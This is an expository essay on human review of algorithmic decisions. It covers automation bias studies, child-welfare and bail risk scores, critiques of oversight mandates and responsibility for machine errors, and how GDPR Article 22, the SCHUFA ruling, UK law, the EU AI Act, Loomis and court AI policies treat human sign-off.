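The bail judges' typical fault was overriding the machine badly, but reviewers can also approve what they should have rejected. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output because a machine produced it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error it causes. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, like a pilot who stops checking the instruments. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, like a doctor who orders an invasive test that the patient's notes show is unnecessary. The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a machine make mistakes ignore it even when it is more accurate than they are.

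To show automation bias, a researcher has to separate trust in the machine from trust in the answer. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did this by giving education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22% further from the objective rating if the label said AI. More than half of this effect came from the experts seeing the AI as more able and more responsible when its score was too harsh. When the score was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

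A European Commission experiment found a different pattern. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The "applicants" were 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if that person had done more sums or repaid more money.

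Some professionals decided alone. Others saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told those who saw grades which kind of AI had produced them, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals followed both kinds equally often.

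The professionals didn't follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, so Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Yet this weak influence was enough to cause discrimination. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men. A low rate of agreement with the machine therefore doesn't show that reviewers are keeping its bias out of their decisions.

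### A faulty score in Pittsburgh's county

The best evidence that reviewers can compensate for a machine's errors comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's child protection hotline decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20 for each family. They needed a supervisor's approval to drop a report with one of the highest scores. For more than a year, the fault entered zeros into the scoring program in place of some of the family's records, so the workers sometimes saw a wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores.

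When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the families whose score should have been higher, but only about 30% of the others. The investigators who visited the families then opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low and 15% of the rest. The workers seem to have picked out families who needed attention. They were worse at recognising scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale, where they were more likely to drop a report if its score should have been lower.

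The workers may never have noticed that a score was wrong. They could have reached the same decision from the phone call and the family's records, whatever the score. But they weren't ignoring the scores altogether, because after the county introduced them, workers investigated 71% of the highest-risk families, up from 58%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues give several likely reasons for the workers' success. The workers heard the allegation, which the score left out, and could look up the family's true history in the same records the program had misread. They also had time to look, and had learned to judge cases before the score existed. Workers who have always had a score might not do as well.

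### Reviewers whom the score hardly moved

Automation bias seems to have been rare in Douglas County, Colorado, but the machine's risk score had little chance to help there. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, transcribed team meetings about 207 reports of suspected abuse or neglect. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see a score. Those teams were supposed to discuss the report, look at the score, and then decide. Teams spent about 12 minutes on each report on average.

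When the score matched the team's judgment, the team was pleased and moved on. Caseworkers found scores near the middle of the scale useless, because they had to either investigate or not. When the score contradicted their judgment, they usually explained why it must be wrong. Some of their explanations were good. The score didn't take the new report into account, so it couldn't reflect that a parent had just injured a child, or that a social worker was already helping the family. Other explanations were guesses about a tool they knew little about. Some caseworkers admitted that they hadn't read the training materials, and some expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, although the tool didn't use them.

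The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In one, the team had decided to drop a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker pointed out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of a child's cuts. This is how a score is supposed to help, but in the other cases the team had usually decided before it looked at the score. The transcripts don't show how often the teams were right.

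College admissions officers were similarly hard to influence. For *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two models that predicted about equally well whom a selective American university would admit. The models scored 73% of the 19,545 applicants differently, and the researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers saw. If the officers had deferred to the scores, an applicant's chances would have depended on an arbitrary choice between two models.

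Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4% of those whose higher score was shown and 4.0% of those whose lower score was shown, a difference that could easily be chance. But so few applicants get in that the experiment can't rule out an increase of about a quarter in an applicant's chance of a place. It also can't show whether the officers chose well, because nobody knows which applicants should have been admitted.

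### Why some reviewers help

The table puts the reviewers who improved on the machine first and those whose effect is unknown last.

| Reviewers | Did they help? | What could they use that the machine didn't? |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny hotline workers | Yes, they often made up for wrong scores | The phone call and the correct records |
| The best tenth of the bail judges | Yes | Notes on health, drug use and money |
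| The other bail judges | No, they did worse than the algorithm | The same notes |
| Hiring and lending professionals | No, the generic AI still led to discrimination | Nothing about the applicants |
| Graders with a harsh score | Less if the label said AI | Their own reading of the work |
| Douglas County caseworkers | Unknown | The new report and local knowledge |
| Admissions officers | Unknown | Recommendation letters and school reports |

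People seem to need extra information to beat an accurate machine, but having it isn't enough, because the same page of notes helped some bail judges and misled others.

Time affects whether reviewers can use the information they have. In research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, time pressure and complicated tasks made people rely too much on machines. The bail judges usually made up their minds from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. But the Douglas County teams had longer and still seldom reconsidered, so it also matters when reviewers see the machine's answer. Reviewers who see it first may stop looking for anything else, while those who see it last may look only for reasons to dismiss it. Some experiments have found that people do better when they have to make a preliminary decision before seeing the recommendation, but the transcripts suggest they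 also need a reason to reopen that decision.

Officials often lack a reason to override the software, because incentives favour whatever decision is easiest to defend. Suppose an official thinks there is a 60% chance that the software's proposal is wrong. If she overrides it and is mistaken, she takes all the blame, say 10 points. If she approves it and it is wrong, she can point to the software and takes only 3 points. Overriding therefore brings her 4 points of blame on average (40% of 10) and approving brings 1.8 (60% of 3), so she has good reason to approve a proposal that she thinks is probably wrong.

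The economist Alex Albright compared Kentucky bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. McKay (2025) notes in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed the judges' decisions even when the risk predictions stayed the same. Albright thinks the recommendation made leniency safer for the judge, who could share the blame if a released defendant committed a crime.

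More public scrutiny doesn't necessarily help. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote, then went back to normal. Misconduct changed little. Voters are more likely to hear about a released defendant who commits a crime than about a jailed one who would have done nothing wrong, so they mainly punish judges for releasing the wrong person.

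The freedom to override can reduce unfairness in one place and increase it in another. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which the Allegheny workers' judgment narrowed the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children to 9%, from the 20% the algorithm alone would have produced. They also cite Albright's finding that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a recommendation and impose harsher terms when the defendant was Black.

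### Can a rule requiring oversight do harm?

Lawmakers often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and manuals that do this. Some restrict only decisions made without any human involvement. Others tell officials to use their discretion, or require "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green argues that most of the evidence shows people can't do what these policies ask of them. He also thinks the policies do harm by reassuring the public about systems that a government shouldn't use.

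Green's main example is the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced after seeing his COMPAS score. The state's Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in the score, but allowed judges to use it as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. There is no point in showing judges a score that may never change a sentence, and if it may change one, the court has to decide whether it is good enough to do so, because a warning to the judge doesn't make it more accurate.

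Green makes a similar objection to guidance that treats a decision as fully automated if reviewers agree with the machine too often. Such guidance encourages reviewers to disagree for appearances' sake, which the arithmetic shows is harmful when the machine is usually right. Green says an agency that trusts its software only if people often overrule it should improve the software or stop using it.

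Better training and better screens may not solve the problem. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which training reduced automation bias without eliminating it. Agencies also often buy software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, which can be harder than making the predictions.

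Green would instead require an agency to justify in writing its use of an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, and to give evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would have to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

The best reply is that most of his evidence concerns machines that are working normally, and an office also needs protection from a machine that breaks. Suppose an office makes 1,000 decisions a month. In an ordinary month, it gets ten fewer right because of its reviewers, but in a month when the software misreads its records, the reviewers prevent 300 wrong decisions. If that happens once every two years, the office gets 230 fewer decisions right over the 23 ordinary months and 300 more right in the bad one. In Allegheny County, software acting alone would have dropped reports about some children because their histories appeared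 blank.

But the hotline workers made up for the fault one family at a time, and someone else had to find it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a job for several people. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct the AI's report on one patient, while a system designer watches for errors that build up over many patients and a compliance officer can insist on retraining. Dividing the work this way is a better answer to Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms than to his claim about policy. He already accepts oversight that an agency has tested, and few of the rules he surveyed require a test.

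Green's political argument is harder to assess. He gives examples of officials who used human oversight to defend a doubtful system, but doesn't show how many of those systems agencies would have abandoned without it. Australia's government went ahead with Robodebt after removing most of the human checks, so removing the reassurance of a reviewer doesn't always make officials more cautious. Green is more convincing when he says that no reviewer can repair a system with an unjust purpose. If a city shouldn't be tracking protesters' faces, having an officer carefully confirm each match doesn't make the tracking acceptable.

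### When nobody seems to be to blame

Even a reviewer who catches few errors might be worth having if somebody has to answer for the machine's errors. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the decisions of machines that learn can cause harm for which no person can fairly be blamed. He called this a responsibility gap.

1. People are fairly to blame for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control its behaviour.
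2. A machine that learns acts on patterns it has picked up from experience, not only on rules that its makers wrote.
3. So neither its makers nor its users can fully foresee or control what it will do.
4. The machine itself can't be blamed.
5. So there are some harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

Matthias thought that society had to either give up such machines or face the gap.

The argument doesn't justify its step from single decisions to the whole system. An office whose software gets 100 in every 1,000 claims wrong can foresee that about 100 of those claimants will suffer, but not which ones. If it has no way of finding and compensating them, it is to blame for that, even if nobody can explain the individual errors. Robodebt left no gap in responsibility either, because officials had been warned that its rule was unlawful.

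There may be nobody to blame when an office has tested its software carefully and it still fails in a way that nobody could reasonably have expected. But blame is only one part of responsibility. An employer often has to pay for an employee's mistake without having done anything wrong. Similarly, an office can owe a claimant an explanation and her money back even if nobody there deserves punishment.

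### When the wrong person takes the blame

In practice, organisations often blame whoever was closest to the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and how the media covered them. She compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human, according to a summary by EPIC, an ethnography organisation.

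Green describes a case from Detroit that fits the idea. Police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers. The chief said that the investigation had failed, not the technology, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have noticed that the match was wrong, but they hadn't chosen to use a system that was so unreliable.

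Sign-off can therefore make responsibility look clearer than it is. A claimant can see who signed a refusal letter, but that person may have had five minutes to read the file and no influence over the software. The letter doesn't name the people who bought the software and set the time limit.

Moor answered both problems by arguing that people who give a machine the power to decide stay responsible for that choice. A director can't pass that responsibility to the software, because it can't be sued or feel shame, and she shouldn't be able to pass it to a junior reviewer either. Moor's principle is less helpful when many people shared in the choice. A minister may have demanded savings, a supplier may have exaggerated the software's accuracy, and a manager may have cut the time for each review. An office can reduce the confusion by writing down, before it starts using the software, who answers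 for the choice of software, the working conditions and each individual decision.

### What makes a signature fair

It is fair to hold a reviewer responsible for an individual decision only if she could have decided differently and had what she needed to see that she should. Gaube and colleagues warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. They say these people need understanding, control, enough time and clearly assigned duties.

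She needs the original file as well as the software's summary, so that she can notice a history that is wrongly blank. She needs to know which facts the software uses, what it leaves out and how often it is wrong. She also needs to hear how her past decisions turned out. The professionals in the Commission's experiment complained that they got no such feedback, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software.

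An office that bought software to save time saves none if the reviewer has to check every proposal and a proper check takes her as long as deciding the claim herself. The office can then have her properly review fewer decisions, such as only the refusals, or it can admit that the software is deciding. If it gives her two minutes to check a 40-page file, the software is already deciding, even if the office doesn't say so.

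She must also have real authority to change the outcome, and to get somebody to investigate if she sees the same fault repeatedly. Requiring a second opinion on overrides doesn't have to take that authority away. Allegheny's workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop the highest-scoring reports, and still dropped about a third of them.

Finally, the person who signs off must not be penalized for disagreeing with the machine. An office that asks for a written reason for every override, and none for an approval, penalizes her by making disagreement more work, even if no manager complains. It could also ask for reasons for a random sample of approvals, and judge her by what she knew at the time, whichever way she decided. She can still be blamed for carelessness. If she had the file, an hour to read it and the power to refuse, but signed without looking, she is largely responsible for the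 mistake.

An office can test whether its reviewers have all this by mixing deliberately wrong proposals into their work, much as the grading experiment did, and stopping those decisions before they reach anyone. If the reviewers catch 10 out of 50, the office knows that most of the software's real errors are probably getting through too. If it changes nothing and the woman with the unopened letters wrongly loses her housing benefit, the managers who saw the test results have more to answer for than the official who signed her letter.

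## Where does the law require a human decision?

Whether an official may legally sign a refusal without reading the file depends on where she works, because legislators and courts differ on when a machine has replaced an official rather than helped her. The rules also serve different purposes. Some exist to ensure that humans judge people, but most exist to get a machine's mistakes corrected or to make sure that somebody answers for them.

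### Article 22, phrase by phrase

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions that machines make about them. The Court of Justice of the EU, the EU's highest court, explained in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) that this is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. That helps people like the woman with the unopened letters, who may never learn that a machine refused her.

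The regulation doesn't state how much a person has to do before a decision is no longer "based solely on automated processing." In guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection authorities wrote that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. They rejected the literal reading, under which one click would be enough. Nevada's referees would have the authority but not the time to consider all the data, so in Europe many of their rulings would probably count as solely automated.

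The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test in 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed on suspicion of fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was hardly more than symbolic. The penalties can be large. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links Article 22 to an €825 million fine on Uber.

The rule applies when a fully automated decision has "legal effects" on a person or "similarly significantly affects" them. Stopping a benefit has a legal effect because it changes what the claimant is entitled to. As examples of similarly significant effects, the regulation's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruiting without human intervention. The two phrases cover most consequential decisions, although a separate directive with a similar rule applies to the police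 and criminal courts. The wording does not require the effect to be bad, so a welfare office that let software approve the clear claims and left refusals to people would still need an exception for the approvals.

Article 22 permits a solely automated decision in three situations: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Most of the argument is about what counts as "necessary". The 2018 guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to draw up a shortlist. An employer with 300 applications would find it harder to show this need, since a manager could read them all in a few days.

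Someone who receives an automated decision under the contract or consent exception can at least demand human intervention, give their own point of view and contest the result. When a law authorises the decision, Article 22 mentions only "suitable measures", but the court held that these must include the same rights. In all these cases a person steps in only after the machine has decided, and only if somebody asks, so the right to human intervention mostly helps people who complain. The prohibition also protects people who don't.

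The court said the purpose of Article 22 is to protect people from the particular risks of automated processing, such as errors and discrimination. The article fits poorly with the view that only beings who share human experience should judge people, because a bank can set it aside when a contract makes automation necessary. An organisation that openly relies on an exception doesn't need a human sign-off, but without an exception, a token sign-off doesn't satisfy the article.

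### When the score is the decision

The 2023 judgment concerned SCHUFA, a private German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some that she thought was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that the lenders made the actual decisions.

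SCHUFA said it had not made a decision, and the lender, which had, didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. If SCHUFA was right, OQ could not get an explanation from anyone. The court avoided this result by treating the score itself as a decision under Article 22.

1. The regulation doesn't define "decision". The court read the word broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
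2. Software alone produced the score, so the decision was solely automated.
3. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". The score therefore affected people significantly.

The court looked at the calculation of the score, in which no person took part, and asked how much the score mattered to the bank's decision. It did not find that bank employees were signing refusals without thinking. The same reasoning applies even if an employee reads each file, unless the employee influences the decision enough that the score no longer plays what the court called a "determining role".

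The court refused to treat SCHUFA's scores as mere preparation for a decision, because that would let companies get around Article 22. This is a problem for the employer whose software passes 15 of 300 applications to a manager, since the employer might describe the screening as mere preparation for the manager's choice. The court's reasoning could also apply to the firm that sells a screening tool, if that firm produces the scores and employers reject nearly everyone who scores badly.

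It is less clear how far the ruling extends. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that it was debatable whether a SCHUFA score was a decision at all, and that the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders used it. Suppose one bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores and another refuses 60. The first bank's score is almost certainly a decision, but the judgment gives no refusal rate at which the second bank's score would also count as one. It also doesn't address why the first bank agrees with the score so often. Its loan officers may be careless, or they may read every file closely and find that the score is usually right. As with the guidance that Green criticises, a bank could make its scores less likely to count as decisions by overriding accurate ones for the sake of appearances.

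SCHUFA also needed an exception that covered it, which was hard to find because its contracts are with lenders, not borrowers. The remaining candidate was a German statute on scoring. The referring court had serious doubts about the statute because it regulates the use of a score, not its creation.

The ruling mainly protects accountability, by putting the duty to explain on the company that is able to explain. In February 2025, the court decided a case about Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian business, in which the applicant had been refused a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. The court added that people are entitled to learn the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much to disclose.

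### The attempt to loosen the rule

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU rules on data. One change would have made the article begin with a permission instead of a prohibition. The Commission's explanation, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), describes solely automated decisions as allowed when specific conditions are met. The three conditions would have stayed the same, but courts would have had less reason to read them narrowly, as they tend to do with exceptions to a prohibition.

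The other change would let a company treat an automated decision as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. The employer with 300 applications would no longer have to explain why a manager couldn't read them.

The Council, which represents the member states, at first seemed to reject all the proposed changes to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a European network of digital rights groups, welcomed their apparent removal from the Council's first compromise. But an April explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a new version that keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions while adopting the Commission's looser reading of "necessary". The draft that the Council of the EU (2026) discussed in May kept that reading. Under that draft, companies should also choose the least intrusive of several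 equally effective automated methods, a comparison that leaves out human decisions.

The Council was due to agree its position in June, but Germany and seven other states asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*. The Council agreed it on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* summarises the position without mentioning Article 22. The spring drafts are an uncertain guide to the October text, because the Council changed its position on at least one other point. In April its presidency proposed dropping a new article on using personal data for AI, but by October the article was back, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*.

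None of this is law yet. When the Council agreed its position, the European Parliament still had to adopt its own position before the two could negotiate. Until they agree and the new law takes effect, the existing Article 22 applies.

### Britain permits more

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since replaced Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation may generally make significant decisions by software alone if it tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, get human intervention and contest the result.

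A stricter rule still applies to decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. Such decisions generally require the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest. If the woman who missed her interview explained that depression had kept her from opening her post, software that factored this in would be relying on health data, so the stricter rule would apply.

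The table compares the positions for a lender that wants software alone to refuse loans. The software would use only ordinary financial data, and the lender has staff who could read the applications.

| Rule | Starting point | May the lender automate the refusals? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR today | Prohibited, with exceptions | Doubtful without explicit consent or a law that allows it |
| Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Allowed on listed grounds | Yes, if the decision is otherwise necessary for the contract |
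| Council drafts, April and May 2026 | Prohibited, with exceptions | Yes, on the same condition |
| UK law | Allowed with safeguards | Yes |

British law is clearer than the GDPR about token sign-offs. The official text, *Automated individual decision-making*, counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A click by someone who hasn't considered the case shouldn't count as meaningful involvement. But ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, so a future government could lower the standard without a new act of parliament.

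A British organisation also gains less than an EU one by pretending that a person decided. In the EU, a fake reviewer can make an unlawful decision look lawful. A British lender can usually admit that software decides and offer a review afterwards. This is more honest, and it may be better for applicants who ask for a review, since the reviewer needn't pretend to have judged the case already, but those who don't ask will have only the software's decision.

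The British rule protects error correction much more than human judgment. Its success depends partly on how many people ask for a review.

### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

Article 22 applies to any automated decision using personal data, however simple the software. The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies only to AI, and places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems for choosing job applicants, scoring borrowers, assessing claims for public benefits, and helping judges research facts and law. Article 22 would cover a scheme like Robodebt, but the AI Act might not, because its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules people have written.

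Article 14 of the Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- stop the system.

Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An office that gives the job to a junior clerk who isn't allowed to disagree would break this rule.

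But Article 14 is mostly about what an overseer can do. It doesn't generally require a person to judge each case, and it sets no minimum for how many errors reviewers must catch. A trained reviewer with all these powers could still approve everything the system proposes. Someone would then have to show that the oversight was ineffective, and a high approval rate is weak evidence of that if the system is usually right. Asking people to stay aware of automation bias is a modest remedy, since even training doesn't remove it.

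Article 14 sets a much firmer rule for software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must each confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. In a case like the wrongful arrest in Detroit, two people would have had to check the match. Yet EU or national law may exempt the police and border authorities, whose mistakes can lead to someone being detained, where lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate.

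The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them. This right applies even if a person made the final decision, so an organisation can't avoid it by having someone sign off on the system's output. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Together with Article 14, this right protects error correction and accountability. The clearest support for shared human judgment is in the preamble, which states that AI may support judges but that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". A preamble helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create a duty by itself.

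Most of these duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that governments confirmed the compromise in May. The Council of the EU (2026) later recorded the amendment's adoption, which the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* dates to 29 June. High-risk AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, has until August 2028. A European welfare office that installs a scoring system this winter must comply with Article 22 immediately, but not yet with Article 14.

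### Loomis and the score that may not decide

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. The Wisconsin Supreme Court decided the leading American case on risk scores in sentencing, State v. Loomis, in 2016. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. His COMPAS scores indicated a high risk of reoffending, and the trial judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

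Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process, partly because it was based on data about groups and he was entitled to an individualized sentence. The court said this objection would have been stronger if the score had determined the sentence. It upheld the sentence but set limits for later cases. Judges may not use a score to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be, and they must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Any report that gives a judge a COMPAS score must carry written warnings, including that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups, and that some studies have raised concerns about how they classify minority offenders.

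The limits are hard to apply because the court also let judges use a score to help decide whether someone can safely serve a sentence in the community. For many defendants, that is nearly the same question as whether they go to prison. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it. A judge who has seen a high score may sincerely believe she only considered it, and have no way of knowing how she would have ruled without it.

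In SCHUFA, the European court looked at what usually happened to people with low scores, while in Loomis the Wisconsin court looked at the reasons one judge gave. Suppose Wisconsin judges sent 97 of every 100 high-scoring offenders to prison and always listed other reasons, such as the offender's record. The European approach would give grounds for treating the score as the decision. Under Loomis, each prison sentence could be upheld because the judge had named an independent factor.

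Loomis therefore protects accountability to a limited extent, since a human judge has to give reasons in public and a higher court can review them. A judge who merely signed off on a score wouldn't meet the requirement, but one who let the score decide the outcome and then wrote down other reasons probably would. The war-crimes experiment suggests that judges' stated reasons can leave out what influenced their decisions.

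French law is stricter. When a court decision involves assessing someone's behaviour, the court may not base it on automated processing that evaluates aspects of their personality. A judge who based a prison sentence on a score produced this way would break the rule, even if the judgment also gave other reasons.

### Courts that insist on a human judge

Rules for courts come closest to protecting shared human judgment, because they usually apply even when people consent to a machine's decision or the software performs well. China's Supreme People's Court said in 2022 that AI must not decide cases in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. Judges may consult AI output, but they remain responsible for the judgment.

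In July 2025, the High Court of Kerala in India issued a policy that bars judges in the state's lower courts and their staff from using AI to arrive at findings, orders or judgments. They may use approved tools for supporting tasks, such as translation, if a qualified person checks the results. Breaking the policy can lead to disciplinary action. A judge who signed a ruling that a chatbot had reasoned out would be in breach even if she agreed with every word, because the policy covers how she reached the result.

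In December 2025, UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, published guidelines for courts and tribunals that treat AI as support for judges, not as a substitute. The guidelines aren't binding, so they wouldn't legally prevent a country from adopting an AI judge for small claims.

Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, argues that the right to a fair tribunal requires a human judge. If she is right, many governments are already obliged to provide one, because the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees everyone "a competent, independent and impartial tribunal" for criminal charges and many civil disputes. An AI judge would then be unlawful even if it made fewer mistakes than the judges it replaced.

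The covenant doesn't explicitly require judges to be human. Its drafters finished work in 1966 and had no reason to consider anything else, so their silence is weak evidence for either side. Of the qualities they listed, a machine could most plausibly demonstrate competence, for example in a blind contest like Volokh's. Independence is more difficult because whoever trains, updates or pays for the software can change how it decides. A government that wanted friendlier rulings would need to influence one supplier instead of hundreds of judges. A court could reduce that danger by owning its software and publishing every change. If independence were the only reason for requiring a human judge, the requirement would weaken as those protections improved. A permanent requirement needs a different argument, such as role-reversibility or the value of being heard by another person, and neither is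 clearly in the covenant's text.

In Satterthwaite's view, a judge who signs a machine's ruling without judging the case denies the parties a fair tribunal, just as a machine ruling alone would. This is hard to detect because judges deliberate in private. A regulator can ask a bank how often its loan officers depart from a score, but a government that could inspect judges' deliberations could also put pressure on them. Kerala requires its courts to record every use of AI, including the tool and how a person checked its output. Such a record can show that a judge signed a draft two minutes after opening it, but not whether a judge who kept a draft open for an hour was thinking about the case.
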